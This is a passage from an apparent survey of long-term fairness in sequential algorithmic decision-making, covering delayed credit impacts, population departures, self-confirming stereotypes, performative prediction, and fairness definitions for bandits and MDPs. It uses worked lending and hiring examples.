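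A lender can profit from making a first loan at an expected loss, because it can stop lending if the borrower defaults and continue if the borrower repays. When an applicant has exactly an 80% chance of repaying, the lender expects to break even on the first loan. If repaying raises that chance to 85%, the next loan earns the lender \$25 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more, so the first loan creates an expected \$20 of future profit. With a 78% applicant whose chance would rise to 83%, the lender expects to lose \$10 on the first loan and gain about \$12 later.

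On the FICO data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that small weights on fairness were worse for both sides after deployment when the lender's costs came only from the loans it made. Their comparison covers the lender's results on the changed population but omits its initial losses on the extra loans, which a lender would have to include before concluding that fairness pays for itself. The result is also less certain for a rule that aims to equalise the groups, because it can cut profitable lending to the advantaged group.

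Some measures in this analysis improve when people are worse off. If the lender judges itself by how accurately it separates good risks from bad, a default can improve its results, because the borrower's lower score makes the next refusal an easier decision. The count of wrongful refusals, on which equal opportunity depends, can also fall when people are harmed. If being refused damages people more than defaulting would, a stricter lender can leave some applicants unable to repay. Refusing them then no longer counts as wrongful, so measured unfairness falls.

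### Credit scores and welfare

A credit score is a narrow measure of how a borrower is doing. Someone who buys a car to get to work may be better off even if the loan ends in default. Average scores also hide individual losses. In the 70% band, the average rises even though six of the 20 borrowers default and lose 150 points each, because the other 14 gain 75 points each. Liu and colleagues note that much of their analysis would work for any measure of well-being, and they leave variation between individuals to future research.

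*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses wealth instead of credit scores. Its simulated population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women draws on a real income dataset in which men start out wealthier. A borrower who repays becomes wealthier and applies for loans more often. The lender learns its policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm that accounts for how people respond to that policy. The table shows average results from ten runs with three different goals.

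| What the lender maximised | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The equal-opportunity penalty made almost no difference, and the small fall in the wealth gap was well within the variation between runs. The lender soon equalised the true positive rates, so the penalty stopped affecting its choices and the lender behaved much like the pure profit-maximiser. Men then filed about four times as many applications as women and received about four times as many loans per person. A penalty on the wealth gap kept influencing the lender because the gap tended to reopen, but it reduced the lender's profit by about a third.

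The mechanism here differs from the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues described, although Palit and colleagues present it as the same. A default in Eutopia leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so overlending cannot make borrowers poorer. Women fall behind because they receive too few loans. The wealth penalty's success also depended on the learning algorithm. A standard reinforcement learner with the same penalty earned only 0.37 million and left an average gap of 745, with enormous variation between runs.

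Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy, in which the lender maximises the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example with 900 people in group B, the lender would approve group A's 70% band as well as the top one. That would reduce its expected profit of \$61,750 by \$1,000 and raise group A's average gain from 10.5 points to 12. The lender would need a good estimate of how loans affect scores. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 225 points instead of 150, the same policy would raise the group's average by only 6 points, less than the 9 points it would gain from a lender that pursued profit alone.

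### Evidence from real credit markets

*The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports a median credit score of 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. The difference in average scores is 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at age 60. A gap that appears so early and then barely changes is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which each round of lending drives the groups further apart. Lending could still have a delayed impact, widening the gap while other forces narrow it. To isolate the effect of lending, researchers would have to compare similar applicants who faced different approval rules and follow their scores for years.

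Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that widely used American credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for historically under-served groups. Their data covered 50 million people, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. To get around the selective labels problem, they estimated rejected mortgage applicants' default risk from their records on other debts, such as car loans.

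Noise in credit scores can have a similar effect to the systematic underestimation in Liu and colleagues' analysis. Suppose a lender cannot distinguish an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying from one with a 60% chance, so it treats both as having a 75% chance and refuses both. Had it approved both, their scores would have risen by almost 19 points on average. In this case, a somewhat lower threshold for the group with noisier scores would help its members on average, although the loan would be expected to lower the score of the applicant with a 60% chance of repaying.

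Blattner and Nelson trace the noise mainly to thin credit files, which contain little borrowing history. An applicant who is turned down misses the chance to build that history, which is another reason to doubt that refusal is harmless. According to an extract from Stanford's account on Giving Compass, one or two small blemishes, such as a late payment many years ago, can also do outsized damage to the score of someone with a short record. The penalty for default may therefore be largest in the groups that fairness rules are supposed to help. A smaller increase in lending to those groups would then be enough to cause active harm.

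In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault and co-authors found that using separate thresholds for lower-income neighbourhoods reduced disparities but also classified more people who later defaulted as good risks. More sophisticated prediction models made this trade-off less severe. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that better models can help only to a point, because they cannot recover information missing from a thin credit file.

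## How people leave or adapt in response to an agent

A default lowers a borrower's credit score automatically, but people also respond to agents by choice. Someone who gets poor service may stop using it, and someone who expects a refusal may decide learning a skill is not worth the effort. A one-shot audit cannot capture either response, because the people in its sample have already turned up and their qualifications are fixed.

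### How a small group shrinks

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service whose users leave when it works badly for them. The number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$N_k(t+1)=N_k(t)\,\nu(R_k(t))+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay (which falls as the error rises), and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average error over everyone who is still there.

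In a hypothetical example, a speech recogniser has a single setting that runs from 0, ideal for accent A, to 1, ideal for accent B. Each group's error rate is the square of the distance between the setting and the group's ideal, so the setting with the lowest average error equals group B's share of the users. Each round, 100 people from each group join, and users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate.

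| | Users in A | Users in B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 16% | 36% | 24% |
| After 1 round | 604 | 356 | 14% | 40% | 23% |
| After 2 rounds | 621 | 315 | 11% | 44% | 22% |
| After 3 rounds | 651 | 276 | 9% | 49% | 21% |

Group B has lost almost a third of its users, and the service has become much worse for those who remain. But the average error has fallen, so a developer who tracked only average error would think the product was improving. Eventually group B consists of little more than the 100 newcomers who join each round, and nearly all of them leave.

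An audit at the start would have found the gap in this example, but it would find nothing if each group began with 400 users. Each group would have a 25% error rate, lose 100 users and gain 100. But this balance is unstable. If group A happens to get ahead by 8 users, its lead grows to 10 in the next round and keeps growing by about a quarter each round. Hashimoto and colleagues derived general conditions for this kind of instability and simulated a case with two groups of 1,000, in which one classifier could serve both groups well. In most runs, both groups did well for about 300 rounds before accuracy fell rapidly for one group.

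A developer can prevent this by minimising the error of the worst-served group. In the recogniser example, this would keep the setting at 0.5, and both groups would settle at 400 users even if they started at 600 and 400. Hashimoto and colleagues' version, called distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It gives no weight to people whose error is below a cutoff and the most weight to those with the largest errors. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans or criminal justice, because the people it serves worst may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

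### Fairness rules and departures

A fairness rule keeps a group from shrinking only if it equalises, across groups, whatever makes people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) adds fairness constraints to the same kind of model. If people leave because of errors, a decision-maker can satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity in every round while one group's share of the population keeps falling. Two groups can have equal approval rates but different error rates, and more people then leave the group with the higher error rate. That group counts for less in the next round's optimisation, which raises its error rate further.

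Small differences in retention add up over time. If equal numbers join each group every round, and 90% of group A and 80% of group B stay each round, group A ends up twice as large as group B. In this model, equalising error rates would keep the groups in proportion to their arrivals. But if people left because they were refused, whether correctly or not, the same reasoning would favour demographic parity. An auditor therefore has to know why people leave before choosing a fairness measure.

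*Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates loan applicants who leave after refusals they see as unjust. Each applicant can see the results of ten others, eight of them from the same group. A refused applicant sees the refusal as unjust if either they could have repaid and this is their second refusal in a row, or the lender is refusing their own group more often than the other among the people they can see. Applicants who would have defaulted also leave once the lender refuses them. The table shows the results at the fifth time step. The last column measures how far the groups' outcomes have diverged through accumulated changes in their characteristics, with 0 as perfectly fair.

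| Lender's rule | Applicants remaining | Gap in retention between groups | Long-term unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal chances at a future date | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

In a study by Dankloff and colleagues, a lender that pursued only accuracy looked fairer than two lenders with standard fairness rules, partly because disadvantaged applicants had left. When the researchers prevented anyone from leaving, that lender's measured unfairness was higher. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by those who remain in it.

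The gap in retention can also mislead, because it can narrow even as the disadvantaged group's retention falls relative to the other group's. For the accuracy-only lender, the gap fell from 26.6 points at the second step to 14.0 at the fifth. With groups of equal size, these figures mean that about 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other remained at the second step, and about 8% and 22% at the fifth. The disadvantaged group's retention therefore fell from roughly two thirds of the other group's to just over one third.

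Some people may also keep applying without ever succeeding. In the Eutopia lending simulation, Palit and colleagues found that 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan from the lender that pursued equal opportunity. Women also gradually stopped applying to that lender. When the lender was penalised for unequal wealth instead, nearly everyone got a loan at some point.

### Self-confirming beliefs about skill

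People who stay may change how much they invest in their own qualifications. Coate and Loury (1993) presented the classic economic model of this in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* They showed that employers' beliefs can create a skill gap between two groups that start out identical, and that the gap then makes those beliefs correct.

In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training before they meet an employer. The employer sees each worker's group and an imperfect test result, then decides whom to promote to a better job. One of their examples uses a test with three results. Say that 70% of trained workers pass and 30% get an unclear result, while 80% of untrained workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. The better job is worth \$9,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly across workers from \$0 to \$10,000. An employer gains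 \$1,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses \$3,000 by promoting an untrained one.

Employers profit from promoting workers with unclear results only if at least two thirds of the workers' group have trained. If employers believe this about group A and promote its unclear cases, training raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth \$7,200, so 72% of the group trains and the employers' belief is correct. If employers doubt that enough of group B has trained and turn down its unclear cases, training raises the chance from zero to 70%. That increase is worth \$6,300, so only 63% of the group trains and the employers' doubt is also correct.

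This is a self-confirming equilibrium, and it differs from the lock-in of a bank that has seen only five borrowers. More data would have corrected the bank's wrong estimate, but the employers' estimates are accurate, so testing a few more workers from group B would only confirm them. No single employer can fix the problem by changing its own standard, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet.

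Coate and Loury then required employers to promote both groups at the same rate, which amounts to demographic parity. Suppose group B is only 5% of the workforce. Employers lose the least by promoting some workers in group B who fail the test, since turning down more of group A would affect far more people. But if workers can be promoted without training, they have less reason to train. The share of group B that trains falls from 63% to 54%, then to 44%, and finally settles at 28%.

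| | Group A | Group B, no rule | Group B, equal promotion rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 72% | 63% | 28% |
| Trained workers promoted | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Untrained workers promoted | 20% | 0% | 69% |
| All workers promoted | 77.6% | 44.1% | 77.6% |

With the rule in force, an auditor would find no disparity in promotion rates or true positive rates, although the gap in training has grown from 9 points to 44. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. If the government later removed the rule, employers would again reject unclear cases from group B.

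Coate and Loury also prove that under other conditions, a rule requiring equal promotion rates always eliminates the stereotype and is then no longer needed. Roughly, this happens when the test reveals little about skill or when training is a poor investment for the average worker. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

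### When approval helps and when it discourages

Coate and Loury's workers respond to the standard they expect to face. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, by Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), considers what people do after a decision. An approved borrower may gain resources that help them stay creditworthy, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect. Alternatively, approval may reduce the motivation to become or remain qualified. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of a group that is qualified in round $t$, then

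$$\alpha_{t+1}=g_1\,\alpha_t+g_0\,(1-\alpha_t)$$

where $g_1$ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and $g_0$ the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on how many people the agent approves and on how approval affects them.

For example, a lender might approve 60% of a group's qualified members and 20% of its unqualified members, until a fairness rule raises these rates to 80% and 40%. Suppose approval helps people. Qualified people have a 90% chance of staying qualified after an approval and a 70% chance after a refusal, while unqualified people have a 30% chance of becoming qualified after an approval and a 10% chance after a refusal. If the approval rates stay constant, the rule raises the group's long-run share of qualified people from 44% to 56%. If approval instead discourages people, so that the effects of approval and refusal are swapped,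 the same rule lowers the share from 54% to 46%.

In the full model, the lender adjusts its thresholds each round as the groups change. The researchers prove that if scores are equally informative across groups but the groups respond differently to decisions, both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap when approval helps people and widen it when approval discourages them. In either case, the gap can also stay the same. If the scores differ between groups, these fairness rules can disrupt equality that would have emerged without them.

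Supporting applicants is a safer intervention in this model. Raising the chance that either approved or refused people become or stay qualified always raises the group's long-run qualification rate. Jabbari and Wang (2026) similarly found in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* that simple investment policies can eliminate long-run disparities at a low cost to the decision-maker, though their model is also highly stylised.

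### Gaps that persist under a group-blind rule

Even if an agent applies the same standard to everyone and all groups respond in the same way, an initial gap can last indefinitely. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, assume that people copy successful strategies from others in their own community. If $s_g$ is the share of group $g$ that is qualified, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the average payoffs to qualified and unqualified people, then

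$$s_g(t+1)=s_g(t)\,\frac{W_1}{s_g(t)W_1+(1-s_g(t))W_0}$$

Qualification becomes more common when qualified people do better than unqualified people, and less common when they do worse. How well each does depends on a lender's approval threshold. The lender applies the same threshold to every group and sets it based only on the overall qualification rate. Once qualified and unqualified people do equally well, nobody has a reason to change, whatever the rates in the individual groups. If this happens at an overall rate of 50%, two equally large groups can stay at 70% and 30% just as easily as at 50% each.

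The lender approves qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people, so it would pass an equal-opportunity audit in every round. In a simulation, demographic parity led to a patronising equilibrium like Coate and Loury's. A feedback controller removed the gap by making small adjustments to each group's threshold in proportion to the remaining difference, though this slightly violated equal treatment in the process.

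Raab and Liu think their weakest assumption is that the groups are completely isolated. They expect that even a little copying between groups would eventually close the gap without any intervention.

### Performative prediction and stable points

Many of these models are examples of performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it is meant to predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a model as performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data it produces:

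$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the error, or loss, on a data point $z$. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model, so the developer has no reason to change it. A different model might still do better on the data that *it* would produce, so a stable model is not necessarily the best one.

Stability does not guarantee fairness either. The employers' beliefs that 72% of group A and 63% of group B are trained are stable in the same sense, because new data keep confirming them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple model of how such stability arises. A video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's own prediction, because the platform promotes videos it predicts people will watch. If the current prediction is $p$, the next one is $s+\beta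 p$, where $s$ is the video's quality and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, repeated retraining leads to a stable prediction of $s/(1-\beta)$.

The formula has an implication for fairness, which Hardt does not discuss. Suppose two groups of creators make equally good videos, worth 4 minutes of watch time before promotion. If $\beta$ is 0.2 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the stable predictions are 5 minutes and 8 minutes. Both are accurate, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error for either group.

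Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback. If nothing else changes, each retraining changes the prediction by $\beta$ times the previous change. If both groups' predictions start at zero, the first group's prediction goes to 4 and then 4.8, while the second's goes to 4 and then 6. Three successive versions are therefore enough to reveal the difference. The method fails if outside events also change watch times between versions.

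*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that stable models can have very unequal error rates across groups, and that common fairness methods can fail to correct this and can also disrupt the stability. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cites further work in which models trained to be fair became unfair after deployment. However, *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) shows that a policymaker can use a model's influence to move a population towards equality, and in doing so can satisfy definitions of fairness that normally conflict.

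### Observed and assumed responses

Almost all of the behaviour in these studies is assumed. Hashimoto and colleagues came closest to observing people leave. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, using a keyboard with autocomplete, and asked whether they would keep using it. Among those typing African-American English, about 70% said yes when the model was trained to minimise average error, compared with 85% when it was trained with the robust method. The workers were only stating intentions, and the researchers had assigned their dialects. The researchers also simulated the later rounds of departures because a live experiment would have cost too much.

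Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) ran a laboratory test of Coate and Loury's model of changes in investment. They easily reproduced most features of the outcome in which equal promotion rates eliminate the stereotype, but participants' behaviour diverged from the predicted patronising equilibrium. This is a reason to doubt that more alarming prediction, though a laboratory cannot reproduce years of decisions about education.

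The other studies have less data on how people respond. Dankloff and colleagues used entirely synthetic applicants. The 2019 retention study also used a real income dataset, and the 2020 qualification study used real credit scores and criminal records, but these datasets show people at only one point in time, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond. Those assumptions strongly affect the results. In the simulations based on criminal records, under one of the four types of response considered, reoffending rates kept oscillating in 29% of the 125 versions tested, so an auditor's findings could depend on the month of the audit. The researchers acknowledge that the chances of becoming or staying qualified are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion.

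Departures are easier to study, because a lender already knows which refused applicants apply again. Comparing return rates between groups, among people with similar applications and the same decision, would provide real data for the retention models. The comparison would not show whether people who stayed away had found a better lender or given up on borrowing.

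## Definitions of fairness for a whole run of decisions

A lender can treat two groups equally in each year but unequally over the whole period. Suppose that 100 creditworthy people from group A and 20 from group B apply in the first year, and the lender approves half of each group. In the second year, 100 creditworthy people from group A and 180 from group B apply, and the lender approves 90% of each group. An annual audit of equal opportunity finds no disparity in either year. Over both years, though, the lender has approved 140 of 200 creditworthy applicants from group A, or 70%, and 172 of 200 from group B, or 86%.

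The 16-point gap arises because most of group B applied in the generous year. That might be a coincidence, or the lender might have relaxed its standards to attract group B's business. The annual figures are the same either way. The same effect appeared in the lending simulations where equal true positive rates at every step did not produce equal rates over the whole run.

The two standards can also conflict. After the first year, the lender can satisfy both only by approving exactly half of each group again in the second. If it approves 90% of group A, it has to approve only about 72% of group B to equalise the totals, and creditworthy people in group B who apply that year have a worse chance of approval than those in group A.

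Adding up the annual gaps doesn't solve the problem, because if every gap is zero, so is the sum. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a lender that minimises the sum will also favour people who happen to apply when few others from their group do. In its example, group A has 100 applicants in the first period and one in the second, and the lender can approve only one of the 101. The lender refuses group B's only applicant in the first period and approves all 100 in the second. If it approves group A's lone second-period applicant, the approval rates match in both periods and the summed gap is zero, even though it has approved 1 of 101 applicants from group A and 100 of 101 from group B. If it instead approves one of group A's first-period applicants, the totals are the same, but the second period has a gap of 100 percentage points.

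### Meritocratic fairness in bandits

Researchers first defined fairness over a run of decisions for bandits, where the options might be people or groups competing for the same loan, job or advertising slot. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed what later work calls meritocratic fairness. Let $\pi_j^t$ be the probability that the agent chooses option $j$ in round $t$, and $\mu_j$ the option's true expected reward. The agent is $\delta$-fair if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every pair of options and in every round,

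$$\pi_j^t>\pi_{j'}^t\quad\text{only if}\quad \mu_j>\mu_{j'}$$

The rule allows unequal approval rates, since a group with worse credit may get fewer loans, but it forbids favouring one option over another that is just as good. If the bank with only five borrowers from group B had to choose each day between one applicant from each group, the rule would forbid it from dropping group B after two early defaults, because the groups were equally creditworthy. The rule also forbids the uncertainty bonus in Li and colleagues' hiring algorithm, which favours unfamiliar candidates whether or not they are better.

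The agent doesn't know the true rewards, so it has to give options equal chances until it has enough evidence to tell which is better. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm does this with chained confidence intervals. Suppose a lender makes one loan a day, and its confidence intervals for three groups' repayment rates are 70–82% for A, 60–72% for B and 50–62% for C. A and B might be equally good because their intervals overlap, so they must have equal chances. B and C must too, for the same reason. All three groups therefore get equal chances, even though the lender can already be confident that A is better than C. The intervals narrow as repayments come in. Once C's interval no longer overlaps B's, the lender permanently stops choosing C, and it later separates A from B in the same way.

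This caution is expensive. With $k$ options and $T$ rounds, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{k^3\,T\,\ln(Tk/\delta)}$$

which means nothing until $T$ is well above $k^3$. An ordinary bandit algorithm starts to learn something useful after a number of rounds proportional to $k$. Doubling the number of groups doubles the ordinary algorithm's learning time and multiplies the fair one's by eight.

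Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Their example orders $k$ options so that neighbours' expected rewards are either equal or about $1/(3k)$ apart. The agent needs about $k^2$ observations of an option to tell which, and until then it has to spread its choices evenly over the $k$ options.

When the agent sees information about each applicant, the number of rounds a fair agent needs depends on how that information relates to the reward. The number is manageable if the chance of repayment is a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics. If people repay only when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and no earlier default, the number may grow exponentially with the number of characteristics.

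The more recent *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that fairness increases regret much less under more favorable conditions. In its setting, a platform repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of sellers or creators as customers arrive at random. When rewards are linear in the customer's characteristics, fairness raises the best achievable worst-case regret over $T$ rounds from order $\log T$ to order $\log^2 T$. For a million rounds, this is an increase by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

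Zhang and Wang also prove that a seller who fakes a small number of clicks can cause unfair choices in a constant share of all rounds without changing the rate at which regret grows. This is possible when two sellers are almost equally good, because favouring the worse one barely reduces the platform's revenue. Someone who monitored only revenue would therefore miss the unfairness.

### Calibrated fairness and fairness of exposure

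Meritocratic fairness permits some results that many people would call unfair. A group that is only slightly better can receive every loan. An agent can also choose at random between two groups when one is far better. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues point out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent could even combine the two, always choosing group A when A's candidate is better and choosing at random when B's is.

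*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent must choose each option with a probability equal to its chance of turning out best on that occasion. In the paper's example, one option always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 with a probability of 40% and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average reward, 1.0 against 0.8, so meritocratic fairness lets the agent choose it every time. Calibrated fairness requires a 60–40 split, which lowers the average reward to 0.92. This loss is permanent, unlike the loss from learning under meritocratic fairness.

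Fairness of exposure addresses the same winner-takes-all problem for platforms. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, consider a website that promotes albums on its front page. An ordinary bandit algorithm soon shows only the album with the highest click rate, even if others are nearly as popular. Wang and colleagues instead give each album $a$ a share of exposure proportional to its merit:

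$$\pi(a)=\frac{f(\mu_a)}{\sum_{a'}f(\mu_{a'})}$$

Suppose three albums have click rates of 10%, 9% and 1%. If merit is the click rate, they get 50%, 45% and 5% of the exposure, and the average click rate is 9.1% instead of 10%. If merit is the square of the click rate, the third album's share falls to about half a percent. The website chooses the function $f$, and a steep enough choice again gives nearly all the exposure to the top album, so an auditor would need to examine $f$ as well as the resulting shares.

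Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn these shares while total unfairness grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee fails if merit can fall close to zero or changes too sharply with small differences in reward. They also measure lost reward relative to the best fair policy, so the permanent loss of 0.9 points in the example above would not count as regret.

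Both rules compare rewards directly, which makes little sense when rewards are not comparable across groups. For example, a university that ranks researchers by citations will favour fields where people cite more. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the agent choose the candidate who ranks highest relative to their own group. If each round brings one independent candidate from each group, each candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and the agent keeps learning about every group without a separate exploration phase. This is attractive when a gap in rewards reflects discrimination or incomparable jobs. It would be riskier in lending, where an applicant who ranks highly within their group may still be likely to default.

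*Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2023) combines two of these ideas by guaranteeing each group a minimum share of the choices at every point in the run and using merit to determine the shares within each group.

### Why exact fairness can take too long to learn

In an MDP, an action also affects later states, so Jabbari and colleagues replaced the immediate reward in the meritocratic rule with long-term value. The agent may favour one action over another only if the favoured action leads to a higher total discounted reward, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. An employer could then recruit from a less familiar population at a short-term loss if doing so increased long-term reward.

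They proved that an agent bound by this rule can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. In their example, the states form a chain, and the agent has two actions, one that moves it a step forward and one that sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the agent reaches the last state, it has no data on whether going forward is better than going back, so it has to choose between them by coin toss. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. With 30 states, it takes about a billion. An agent free to favour the forward action could reach the last state in 19 rounds in the first case and 29 in the second.

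Learning time remains exponential if the agent may favour a worse action by a small probability, but letting it treat actions of nearly equal value as interchangeable reduces that time. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm for this weaker rule whose learning time is polynomial in everything except $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The time is exponential in that quantity, which is a serious problem for an agent meant to look far ahead. With two actions, the exponential term is about a thousand when $\gamma=0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

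These are worst cases, and few lenders face a problem like the chain. The larger limitation is that the rule defines value as value to the agent. If a lender profits from loans that damage borrowers' credit, it satisfies the rule when it favours the people whose credit it can damage most profitably.

### Five definitions applied to one lender

Other definitions for MDPs compare what happens to groups. The simplest is parity at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires demographic parity or equal opportunity in every period, as in the annual audits above.

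Parity of total return requires that members of each group receive the same amount on average over the whole run. In the lending version in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), this means that members of both groups get loans equally often. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) proves that for some pairs of groups, no policies bring the returns within a given distance of each other. This can happen when even the best policy for one group gives it a lower return than the other group would get under its worst policy.

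Xu and colleagues define a group's long-term benefit rate as total supply divided by total demand:

$$Z_g=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t S_{g,t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t D_{g,t}\right]}$$

For equal opportunity, $D_{g,t}$ is the number of creditworthy people from group $g$ who apply in period $t$, and $S_{g,t}$ is the number of them the lender approves. Without discounting, these definitions give the 70% and 86% in the opening example.

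A definition can also depend on what happens during the run. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fairness over the long term from fairness at regular intervals or at any time during the process. Finally, an overseer can ignore the decisions and compare the groups' final states, such as their average credit scores.

The two-year lender can illustrate how these differ. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 860, most of whom never apply. Average credit scores start at 660 in group A and 620 in group B. The lender makes no bad loans, each borrower's score rises by 75 points, and nobody else's score changes.

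| Definition | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity at each step: approval rate of creditworthy applicants | 50%, then 90% | 50%, then 90% | Equal |
| Long-term benefit rate | 70% | 86% | A is behind |
| Total return: loans per 100 members after two years | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| The same total, checked after every year | 7.1, then 20 | 1.2, then 20 | B is behind in year 1 |
| Final state: average credit score | 675 | 635 | B is behind |

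An overseer could use this table to argue that the lender is fair, that it has wronged group A, or that it has wronged group B. Parity at each step suits a complaint from an applicant who wants the same chance as others who applied that year. The benefit rate makes more sense when the lender can choose when to be generous. The final state matters most if the purpose is to close an old gap, though the lender did not create the 40-point gap here and may not be able to close it.

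The definitions also require different data. The first two require knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, while loans per member requires only a count of loans and a census. Loans per member also has the advantage of counting people who give up on applying. Both approval rates exclude them, so a lender that discourages applicants can look better on those measures.

In an ordinary MDP, the agent chooses based on the current state, but under a path-dependent definition of fairness it also has to remember who received what. A running count for each group is enough in this example, but over a long run such counts grow without limit and make learning harder. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older decisions less weight, which keeps the memory bounded. If each year's loans keep 90% of their weight the next year, a lender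 that makes at most 100 loans a year will never have a remembered total above 1,000. The drawback is that old disparities fade. A loan refused 22 years ago would count for about a tenth as much as one refused today, and the people affected may not agree that they are owed less.

### Building a constraint into training

Developers usually turn a fairness definition into a penalty. Xu and colleagues' agent maximises

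$$J(\pi)=\eta(\pi)-\alpha\,(Z_A-Z_B)^2$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, such as profit, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fairness. Standard reinforcement learning cannot handle the penalty directly, because it works with rewards that add up over time and a ratio of two totals does not. Xu and colleagues show that the effect of a small policy change on the ratio can be split into its effects on supply and on demand. Each of these is an ordinary total, so a standard algorithm can estimate it.

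The penalty adds a bonus or a charge to each decision. For the two-year lender, with benefit rates of 70% and 86% and $\alpha$ set to \$10,000, one more approval in group A raises that group's rate by 1/200, which reduces the penalty by about $2\times10{,}000\times0.16/200$, or \$16. The lender therefore treats a loan to a creditworthy applicant in group A as worth \$16 more than its profit, and one in group B as worth \$16 less. These amounts shrink as the gap between the two rates closes.

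The penalty can also give the lender a reason to deter creditworthy people in group A from applying. When one more of them applies and is refused, the group's benefit rate falls and the lender loses about \$11. If any of the lender's actions can deter these applications, an overseer should check application numbers alongside the benefit rates.

Xu and colleagues report that their method had the lowest bias of those compared in several simulated environments while keeping rewards high. But a penalty only discourages a gap, so the agent will still accept one when the profit is large enough. The penalty also applies to the policy that training is moving towards, not to the decisions made along the way. Jabbari and colleagues required fairness in every round because an agent that learns on real people may mistreat them for a long time before it becomes fair.

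### Separating immediate and delayed causes

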